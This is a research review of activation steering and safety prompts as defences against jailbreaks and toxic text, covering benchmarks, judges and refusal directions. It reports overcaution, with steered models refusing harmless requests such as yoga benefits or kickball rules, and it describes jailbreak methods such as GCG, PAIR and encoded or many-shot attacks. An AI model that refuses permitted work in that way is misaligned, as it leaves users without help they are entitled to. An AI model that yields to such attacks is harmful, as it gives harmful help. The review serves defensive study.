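# Activation steering and safety prompts as defences against jailbreaks and toxic text

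## Two ways to make a finished model safer, and how they are measured

A chat model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. After training, the numbers that make up the network, called its weights, stay fixed. Some users still find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model help with a request it would otherwise refuse. Models also sometimes produce insulting or hateful text that nobody asked for. More training can reduce both problems, but it takes money and computing time. Activation steering and safety prompts change the finished model's behaviour without changing its weights. A safety prompt is a set of written instructions that a developer places around the user's message. Activation steering alters the numbers that the model computes as it processes and generates text.

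### From text to activations to the next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used in many of the experiments, each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes a change to the vector and adds it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer's attention mechanism also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so by the last layer the final token's vector reflects the whole input. The model converts that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

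A safety prompt is text placed at the start of the model's input. The model processes its words as ordinary tokens, and attention carries information from them to later tokens, which changes the activations for the user's message and the answer. The developer controls these changes only indirectly, by choosing the words.

Steering bypasses the words. At a chosen layer, the developer's code replaces the activation h with

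h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use this formula with a refusal direction as the vector, that is, one that makes refusal more likely. If activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (2, −1), v = (0, 1) and α = 3, the steered activation would be (2, 2). All later layers then work from the altered vector. A negative α pushes the other way, which is how a vector that points towards toxic text can serve to reduce it. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, add a switch to the formula, equal to 1 for tokens that receive the push and 0 for the rest.

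Anyone who can write to the model's input can add a safety prompt, including a company that rents a closed model over the internet. Steering requires code that reads and overwrites activations during the run, so in practice only the firm that operates the model and people who have downloaded an open one can use it. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, lists this dependence on internals among the limitations of such defences and adds that they may transfer poorly between architectures. A steering vector is specific to the model it came from, whereas a developer can paste the same safety prompt into any chat model, though it may not work equally well in each.

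### Refusing and rewording

To resist a jailbreak, a model mostly has to choose between complying and refusing, and the first words of its answer usually show which it chose. Refusing is not enough to solve toxicity. If someone asks for a scene between two angry neighbours, the model should write the scene without slurs, and declining would be a failure. A defence against toxicity therefore has to change the model's wording throughout the text.

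That makes steering against toxicity more damaging to the quality of the prose. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that many tokens in an answer already fit the desired behaviour. Steering those tokens gains little, but it still moves the residual stream away from the values it had in training. These shifts add up over the text, and fluency falls as the steering gets stronger. Clumsy wording matters much less when the model is refusing a harmful request.

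### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive harmful help. If a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, each inside a jailbreak, and 12 of the answers give real assistance, the rate is 12%. A lower rate is safer. Some papers, including *AlphaSteer*, report a defence success rate instead. For those papers, the attack success rates given here are 100% minus the defence success rate.

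How often a model gives harmful help depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. Mia and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no added defence, gave harmful help on 2.51% of plainly worded harmful requests. On a different set of 50 requests, the average across nine jailbreak methods was 34.00%, and single methods ranged from 0% to 76%. A defended model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended model's rate under the same attacks.

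The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Many studies count a request as a success for the attacker if any one of several answers is harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no more effective.

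### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would refuse all 100 jailbreaks in a test, so its attack success rate would be 0%, a perfect score. It would also refuse 100 harmless questions about boiling eggs and filing tax returns, so its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that it refuses, would be 100%.

In experiments by Mia and colleagues, a filter called Prompt Guard reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but it also blocked every harmless prompt in the test. It handled 200 of the 450 prompts correctly (44.44%), and all 200 were the harmful ones.

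That test was XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built to expose needless refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Annotators sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model both declines and helps. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the safe prompts and partially refused another 5. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 6.4%, or 8.4% if partial refusals count, and papers differ on whether to count them. Since the safe prompts are deliberately tricky, the rate probably overstates how often an ordinary user would meet a needless refusal.

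### Measuring what is left of the answer

A model can accept every harmless request and still give worse answers than before. Many papers check for this with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a third model, the judge, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, if the judge gave a probability of 1 on 322 instructions and 0 on the rest, the win rate would be 40%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, so when the baseline is the undefended model, the shortfall from 50% measures how much the defence worsens the answers.

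The judge tends to score long answers higher. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, prompted the same GPT-4 model to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their corrected version fits a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction's difficulty, then sets the length term to zero. With this correction, the concise and detailed prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The bias matters for both defences because either may change the length of answers without changing their quality.

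Scores on mathematics benchmarks don't depend on a judge's opinion, because each problem has a known answer and the score is the percentage solved correctly. The usual choices are GSM8K, made up of school word problems, and the harder MATH500. They can reveal damage that XSTest misses. With one steering method that Sheng and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still complied with 90.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, but its score on both mathematics benchmarks fell to zero. They attribute this to the method's rule for detecting malicious prompts, which wrongly classified the problems as attacks.

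### Toxicity and fluency

The standard test for toxic text is *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The model receives the first half and continues it 25 times. Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

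Researchers summarise the scores in several ways. Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts, and they score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for the first prompt and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for the second.

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | Average of each prompt's worst score: (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity probability | Share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more: 1 of 2 | 50% |
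| Average toxicity | Mean of all six scores | 0.23 |

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a similar multilingual test, uses all three. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that the expected maximum and the toxicity probability both rise with the number of continuations per prompt, so a result from 10 continuations is not comparable with one from 25. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, produced toxic text at least once in 25 continuations for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones.

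A model that produced no text would score well on this measure too, as would one that produced gibberish. The usual check for gibberish is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and at one in fifty it is 50. A rise after steering suggests that the output has become less fluent. The check is rough, because a text that repeats the same phrase over and over is easy to predict and can have a low perplexity.

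### How the judges go wrong

Few researchers read thousands of answers, so software usually decides what counts as harmful help. The crudest method, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Other studies ask a language model to judge the request and answer together. Nguyen and colleagues applied both methods to the same jailbreaks. For one attack, which translates requests into languages with little training data, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0% (144 of 150 cases) and the model-based judge gave 2.7% (4 of 150). When they looked at 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they don't help the attacker.

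Model-based judges also make mistakes. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to jailbreak attempts, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, about 22%. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did on average only slightly better than guessing. Judges are more accurate on a benchmark as a whole, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognised correctly. But the attack success rate is calculated from flagged answers, so false alarms inflate it. The paper's remedy is to multiply the rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. With a precision of one half, a reported rate of 40% becomes 20%.

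Automatic evaluators can also miss real jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a panel of three automatic evaluators with human labels on 600 examples and found that they agreed on 89.0%. The false alarm rate was below 5% for every model. In biology, however, the panel missed 33% of the answers that people had labelled as real jailbreaks, which makes models look safer than they are.

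Comparisons within one study, under one judge, therefore deserve more trust than comparisons between studies. Even comparisons within one study may mislead if a defence changes the style of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a defence that makes a model produce garbled text may confuse judges further, though the paper did not test defences. Steering at high strength can produce such text.

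### The end of Perspective API

Many toxicity scores come from a single classifier, Perspective API. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. They also warned that it overrates the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and lists further faults. The classifier flags slurs that a group has reclaimed, and it misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. A steering method could therefore lower a model's score by making it avoid certain words while its text remains hostile.

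Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without fixed version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version and found that the number of prompts counted as toxic fell by a net 49%. Rescoring the models in HELM, a large public benchmark, changed their toxicity ranking. A paper that copies baseline scores from an older paper and scores only its own method may therefore report an improvement that comes from the change in the classifier.

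As of early December 2026, Jigsaw's Perspective service is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing pieces of text. Text that a newly steered model writes in 2027 will have no Perspective score, so anyone who wants to compare it with earlier methods will have to run those methods again and score everything with a different classifier.

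## How safety prompts change a model's answer

A safety prompt can be a reminder to behave well, examples of refusals, an explicit ranking of goals, or whatever text a search algorithm finds most effective.

### Reminders

In Self-Reminder, the developer adds text before and after the user's message. Both parts include the instruction that the model "should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content". Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, tested the method on 580 inputs, which combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 67.21% to 19.34% against ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and from 20.00% to 4.65% against GPT-4.

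Both models are now long out of date. Without the reminder, jailbreaks often succeeded on ChatGPT, partly because Xie and colleagues kept only those that had worked on it more than 20% of the time. The reminder did much less for Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, where it cut the success rate from 86.69% to 69.62%. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder works only if training has already taught the model to refuse such requests.

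They also tested the opening and the closing separately. Each protected ChatGPT less than the two together, and the opening alone worked better than the closing. Later papers use the name Self-Reminder for several different prompts, so a poor score for Self-Reminder may come from a weaker version. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) puts text on both sides of the request and still addresses the model as ChatGPT, although it tests other models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) puts all the text before the request, and *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) uses only the closing sentence.

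### Example refusals

An in-context defence gives the model examples to imitate. The developer inserts one or two exchanges before the user's message, each showing a harmful request and the model's refusal. The examples need not be about the same subject as the user's request.

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this against GCG, an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to the request. With strings optimised on other models, one example cut the success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 12%, and two cut it to 4%. With a reminder at the start of the input instead, the rate was 39%. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, two examples lowered the rate only from 59% to 48%. When Wei and colleagues optimised the GCG strings against the defended Vicuna itself,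 the rate was 75%, compared with 95% for the undefended model.

Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe source of text:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Here λ is the weight of the harmful source. Suppose each example refusal is at least e^Δ times as probable under the safe source as under the harmful one. By Bayes' rule, k examples then reduce the odds that the next answer comes from the harmful source to at most

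λ / (1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ)

If the odds start at 1 to 4 and each example divides them by ten, one example brings them to 1 to 40 and two to 1 to 400. This would explain why a few examples can have a large effect, but the PAIR result doesn't fit such a rapid decline. The formula assumes that context changes only the weights of the two sources, and it has no term for the persuasive text that a jailbreak adds.

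### Ranking safety above helpfulness

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that a reminder to be safe doesn't tell the model what to do when safety conflicts with helpfulness. Their prompt states the rule that safety comes first, then gives two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. In both examples, the model writes a short analysis of whether answering would break the rule before it responds. The developer can hide this analysis from users.

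They combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions and used a trained classifier to judge the 1,000 answers from each model.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With Self-Reminder | With goal prioritisation | AlpacaEval win rate, undefended | With goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
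| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 78.0% | 68.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 91.0% | 81.0% |

Goal prioritisation beat Self-Reminder on every model. Its prompt also adds examples and a reasoning step, so the comparison doesn't establish that ranking the goals made the difference. Among the Vicuna models, the larger ones were more vulnerable without a defence but gained more from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute both to the larger models being better at following instructions, whether from attackers or developers. The prompt lowered Llama2-7B-Chat's AlpacaEval score by 14 points but did not lower GPT-4's.

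### Prompts found by search

A developer can also use a language model to write and revise the reminder. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write five reminders. They then had GPT-4 revise these and a handwritten one, based on how well each worked against a separate set of jailbreaks. The final version protected ChatGPT better than the handwritten reminder. This procedure needs only the models' answers, so it works with closed models.

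Gradient methods need a model's internals during the search, though not afterwards. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, look for a suffix p that minimises

−log P(refusal | A*(x), p)

where x is a harmful request and A* is the jailbreak, out of a given set, that makes a harmful answer most probable while the current suffix is in place. The algorithm selects A* again at regular intervals. Between selections it works through the suffix token by token. For each position it uses gradients to list promising replacements, tries a random batch of them and keeps the one that makes refusal most probable. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, optimise a prefix in a similar way.

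Zhou and colleagues report attack success rates of 6% for GPT-4 and 0% for Llama-2 on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests and attacks. The GPT-4 result shows that a suffix can transfer to a model whose gradients the developer could not access. They also report only a minor effect on harmless prompts, although the formula does not reward the model for answering them.

### Does a safety prompt help a model recognise harm?

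Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, consider two explanations of how safety prompts work. One is that the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones very well, and the prompt helps it do so. In that case, the prompt should move the activations for the two groups further apart. The other is that the model can already tell them apart but often complies with harmful ones anyway, and the prompt makes refusal more likely. In that case, the prompt should move the activations for both groups towards refusal.

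To test this, Zheng and colleagues needed harmful and harmless requests that were otherwise similar. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to do" queries using the same verb. For "capture", the harmful query is about taking a person captive, and the harmless one is about capturing moments with a camera on a family trip. They dropped pairs whose harmless query GPT-3.5 refused and checked the rest by hand. The final set had 100 queries of each kind, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so a model could not tell the groups apart by format or length.

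They ran eight open models of about 7 billion parameters on these queries, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. For every query, they recorded the last layer's activation at the final input token, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. They reduced these activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

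A straight line could largely separate the harmful queries from the harmless ones even without a safety prompt, and adding a prompt did not noticeably widen the gap. The prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually somewhat towards the region where the models refused more often. This evidence favours the refusal explanation, at least for plainly worded requests. Zheng and colleagues note that real requests can be ambiguous. Recognition may matter more when a jailbreak disguises the harm, but the paired queries did not test that.

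### Optimising a prompt through its effect on activations

Zheng and colleagues used this finding to build a method called Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). It starts with a written safety prompt, looks up the vectors for its tokens and trains those vectors directly while the model's weights stay fixed. The trained vectors don't have to match any words, so a developer can't paste them into a closed model's text box.

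DRO first fits a refusal score to the activations of the paired queries:

f(x) = w · g(x) + b

Here x is the last-layer activation, g(x) is its position along four principal components, and w points in the direction in which refusal becomes more likely. For each training query, let d be the score with the trained prompt minus the score with the original prompt. The loss is

−log σ(d) for a harmful query, and −log(1 − σ(d)) for a harmless one,

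where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If the trained prompt raises the score by 2, the loss is about 0.13 for a harmful query and 2.13 for a harmless one. Training therefore pushes harmful queries towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, whereas the handwritten prompts pushed both towards refusal. A similar term preserves the model's ability to tell the two kinds apart. Another penalises changes outside the four components, to protect the rest of the information in the activation.

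MaliciousInstruct is a set of 100 harmful questions unlike the training queries. Without a safety prompt, the eight models complied with an average of 46.9% of them. This fell to 9.8% with Llama-2's official prompt and 1.6% after DRO optimised that prompt. Optimisation also reduced the over-refusal rate on new harmless queries from 7.1% to 2.0%. The AlpacaEval win rate was 62.5% before optimisation and 63.5% after, close to the 65.9% the models achieved without a safety prompt. When DRO was run without its penalty on other changes, the win rate dropped to 52.6%.

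Zheng and colleagues found further support for the refusal explanation by removing parts of the loss. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct was still 7.8% when they removed the refusal term, but 1.8% when they removed the recognition term instead, which is almost as good as the full method.

DRO also helped against GCG, whose average success rate was 54.1% without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the official prompt and 3.1% with the optimised one. But the attack strings came from an undefended Llama-2 model, so these results do not show how DRO would perform against an attacker who optimises against it.

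### Can one added vector replace a prompt?

If a prompt mostly shifts activations in the same direction across inputs, a developer might get the same result by adding a fixed vector. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested this idea with ordinary instructions on three language models and three models that also process images. In one experiment, the researchers gave the language models 1,920 short stories, once with a question about the topic and once with a question about the emotion. At every layer, they recorded the activation at the last input token and looked for a single rule to turn the topic activations into the emotion activations.

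The simplest rule adds the difference between the two averages:

h′ = h + (μ_emotion − μ_topic)

This is activation steering with a steering strength of 1. More flexible rules also rotate and rescale the activations, mix their dimensions in any linear way (an affine map), or pass them through a small neural network. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each rule on some of the stories and tested it on others.

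The added vector accounted for the largest share of the change in activations. To test whether it also changed behaviour, the researchers ran the models with one question, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the transformed version, and let the models continue. The vector moved the answers substantially towards those for the target question, but the more flexible rules came closer. An affine map was the simplest rule that nearly reproduced how the activations were grouped under the target question. A fixed vector can't do this, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged.

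One added vector can therefore reproduce only part of a prompt's effect. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested no safety prompts, and they changed only one token at one layer, so steering at more places might do better. But at the layer where a developer adds it, a fixed vector moves harmful and harmless requests in the same direction and by the same amount. It can reproduce the general push towards refusal that Zheng and colleagues found, but it can't push the two groups in opposite directions at that layer, as DRO tries to do.

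### Where safety prompts fail

The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, and a user can write text that counteracts the instructions. Wei and colleagues measured this effect in Vicuna by putting examples of harmful compliance in the user's message, after the developer's example refusals. Two refusals reduced the attack success rate from 8% to 1% when the user's message contained one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when it contained ten.

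A user's instructions don't always override a safety prompt. Xie and colleagues wrote two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore the surrounding instructions, and Self-Reminder still worked fairly well against both. It worked poorly against a multi-step attack meant to extract private email addresses, reducing the success rate only from 93.20% to 80.00%.

Small changes in the wording of a safety prompt can greatly change how often a model complies with harmful requests, and the effect depends on the model. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 without a safety prompt complied at least once in 20 tries with 65% of the harmful "How to do" queries. Llama-2's official safety prompt reduced this to 20%. A shortened version, which keeps the request to be helpful "while being safe" but drops the list of forbidden content, reduced it only to 55%. On the next version of the Mistral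 model, the short prompt cut the figure from 27% to 3%. A developer who updates the model therefore has to test the prompt again.

A safety prompt can also make a model refuse more harmless queries while preventing little harm. Llama-2-7B-chat complied with none of the harmful "How to do" queries even without a prompt. Adding its official safety prompt raised the share of harmless queries it refused at least once in 20 tries from 4% to 21%. The share of individual answers that were refusals rose less, from 2.7% to 5.6%. The prompt also lowered the success rate of GCG attacks on this model from 2% to 0%. Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence by what it adds to a model's own safety training, and by that standard the prompt added very little.

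Safety prompts also have drawbacks that are harder to see in refusal counts. Xie and colleagues found that Self-Reminder barely changed ChatGPT's average scores on most of the standard language tasks they tried. But accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This may be because ChatGPT chose the cautious "neutral" option more often. It also added more remarks about being a responsible AI, which took up space without helping the user.

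## Adding a refusal direction to every prompt

The simplest steering defence adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt, harmful or not. Against jailbreaks, this vector is a refusal direction, which developers find by comparing activations from two groups of prompts.

### Extracting the direction

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each one, they recorded activations at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started to reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

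r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This method is called difference in means. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes what the groups have in common and leaves their average difference. If each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the vector would be (2, 0).

Harmful and harmless instructions also differ in subject matter, so the vector may capture more than the decision to refuse. Sheng and colleagues compared only harmful prompts. They ran each model on 720, sorted them by whether the model refused or answered, and took equal numbers from both groups. Their vector is the average activation at the last token of the refused prompts minus the average for the answered ones. This should isolate refusal better, although the answered prompts may also be milder.

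Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal directions on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally answered harmless instructions, but adding the direction made them refuse many of these. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B said it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. People with access to a model's activations can also use the direction to weaken its refusals.

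The method can also work in a model without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, obtained a working refusal direction for Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information from token to token in a running state.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate vector. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on separate validation prompts and chose the one that controlled refusal best with little change to the model's other behaviour. They added it to every token, but only at the layer it came from, while Sheng and colleagues steered several middle layers.

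In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) set the strength by trying a short list of values. They kept the smallest one that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stayed below a chosen limit. With vectors of length 1, they used a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. The typical size of an activation varies between models, so these strengths aren't directly comparable, and a developer has to repeat the search for each model. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the text degenerates when the strength is too high, which limits the values worth trying.

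They also found that the source of the direction matters. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a direction estimated from the attention output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream, made the models refuse. A direction estimated from the residual stream itself made them produce degenerate text. A good direction worked about equally well when added at either place. Arditi and colleagues, however, estimated their directions from the residual stream, and those worked. The two groups used largely different models and tests, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

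### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

Suppose a model refuses a request exactly when the activation's position along the refusal direction is above 2. A jailbroken request is at 1, a harmless but sensitive request at 0.8 and an ordinary request at 0. Without steering, the model answers all three.

| Request | No steering | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 1.0, answers | 2.5, refuses | 3.5, refuses |
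| Harmless but sensitive | 0.8, answers | 2.3, refuses | 3.3, refuses |
| Ordinary | 0.0, answers | 1.5, answers | 2.5, refuses |

A strength of 1.5 stops the jailbreak but also makes the model refuse the sensitive request. At 2.5, the model refuses everything. A strength of 1.1 would work here, because it moves the jailbreak to 2.1 but the sensitive request only to 1.9. But if another harmless request started at 1.2, above the jailbreak, no strength could stop the jailbreak without also blocking that request.

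In this simplified model, adding 1.5 to every prompt's score has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 2 to 0.5. The prompts stay in the same order, so a fixed vector makes the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Real models have no sharp threshold, and their later layers can respond to the added vector in complicated ways, but experiments show the same trade-off.

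### What a fixed vector does to real models

Sheng and colleagues tested a fixed refusal vector as a baseline for AlphaSteer, their method that adjusts the steering for each prompt. They applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Each table cell gives the result without steering, then with the fixed vector.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
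|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 50.6% → 0% | 79.4% → 0% | 75.3% → 0.6% |
| Compliance with safe XSTest prompts | 92.4% → 4.0% | 97.2% → 71.6% | 82.0% → 6.0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50.0% → 10.4% | 50.0% → 4.5% | 50.0% → 3.5% |
| GSM8K | 81% → 65% | 96% → 1% | 79% → 0% |
| MATH500 | 45% → 37% | 67% → 2% | 44% → 0% |

The vector stopped nearly every attack, but it badly impaired the models. Llama refused almost all the safe XSTest prompts but still solved most of the school mathematics problems. Qwen complied with 71.6% of the safe prompts but solved almost no mathematics problems. The judge counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, even if it was wrong, so the XSTest score did not reflect how bad Qwen's answers had become.

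In Sheng and colleagues' examples, Llama refused to summarise the plot of *Breaking Bad*. Qwen, asked how to play kickball, first declined and then rambled about which game the user meant. Gemma, asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, said that it could not give medical advice and offered general guidelines instead.

Some of the blocked attacks also ended in nonsense instead of a refusal. When one jailbreak sent Llama an encoded request, the steered model replied with encoded gibberish. The attack success rate for that type of jailbreak was 0%, so the judge apparently counted such replies as refusals. The attacker gets no help either way, but the success rate alone doesn't show that the model has stopped working properly.

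The 0% result also depends on the attacks having been prepared without the steering in place. When Sheng and colleagues optimised GCG strings against the steered Llama, 20.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 42.5% on the undefended model. The fixed vector therefore roughly halved the success rate for an attacker with full access to the steered model, with the same drawbacks for ordinary users.

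### Milder and refined vectors

A developer can give up some protection to keep the model useful. Sheng and colleagues tested two methods that refine the steering but still apply it to every prompt. Jailbreak Antidote changes only part of each activation, while Surgical removes a component of the vector that is associated with needless refusals. On Llama, Jailbreak Antidote reduced average attack success to about 23% and Surgical to about 17%. The AlpacaEval win rate stayed near 47% with both. Compliance with safe XSTest prompts was 84.8% with Jailbreak Antidote but only 62.0% with Surgical.

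Jailbreak Antidote gave Llama no protection against Cipher, an attack that encodes the request. *FineSteer* (2026) also reports that both methods struggle with Cipher and with ReNeLLM, which disguises requests as tasks such as editing code. It attributes this to the vectors being built from refusals of attacks in ordinary text. But Sheng and colleagues' fixed vector, also built without examples of either attack, stopped both on Llama. The milder methods may therefore have failed because they steered too weakly.

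Training a vector instead of computing it from averages doesn't remove the trade-off. *FineSteer* tested BiPO, which learns one vector and applies it to all prompts. BiPO blocked most jailbreaks but also made the models refuse ordinary requests.

### Would a different refusal direction do better?

Models refuse for many reasons, and some refusal directions might be more selective than others. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 directions from different kinds of prompts. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crimes, while others were too vague to answer or asked for things a language model can't do.

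The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when opposite. Most pairs in Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0, so the directions clearly differed.

They then steered the model with each of the 11 directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the model had refused half of each group. With every direction, it refused more of both groups as the steering strength increased, until it refused nearly everything. Even a direction extracted from vague questions made it refuse harmful requests. The style of refusal depended on the direction. Some made the model cite a policy, and others made it ask for missing details or deflect the question. Choosing among these directions would therefore let a developer change the wording of refusals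 but would do little to reduce over-refusal.

### Subtracting a jailbreak vector

Another way to build a vector is to measure what a jailbreak does to the activations and then undo it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, took harmful requests in two versions, one plain and one inside a jailbreak. They computed

v = average of (h_jailbroken − h_plain)

at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. Since the request is the same in both versions, the difference reflects the jailbreak. They made one such vector for each type of jailbreak, using 282 pairs of prompts, and subtracted it at every token while the model ran.

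Ball and colleagues tested each vector on jailbroken requests that had worked on the unsteered model, so the attack success rate before steering was 100%. None of these requests had been used to build that vector. For comparison, they also subtracted a random vector of the same length. They checked the automatic judge's verdicts by hand.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors, average | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors without their harmfulness component |
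|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 56.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 61.3% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 71.4% | 6.6% |

These averages cover attacks of the vector's own type and all the other types tested on that model. The protection carried over well to other types, and even the least effective vector reduced average attack success to 13.9%. A vector built from GCG attacks, which add text that looks like random characters, reduced it to 0% on the three models where the researchers tried it, even though the other jailbreaks used readable devices such as role-play or poems. Results were similar on three Llama models with stronger safety training, where attack success after steering was 0% to 18%, but those tests used only 37 to 50 prompts per model.

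The random vector stopped at least about a third of the attacks, so part of the effect may come just from disturbing the model. However, jailbreak vectors mostly produced clear refusals, while the random vector sometimes produced text that no longer addressed the question.

### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

If one vector can undo many kinds of jailbreak, those jailbreaks probably change the activations in a similar way. The jailbreak vectors support this, since their average cosine similarity with each other was between 0.49 and 0.66 within each of the four models in the table.

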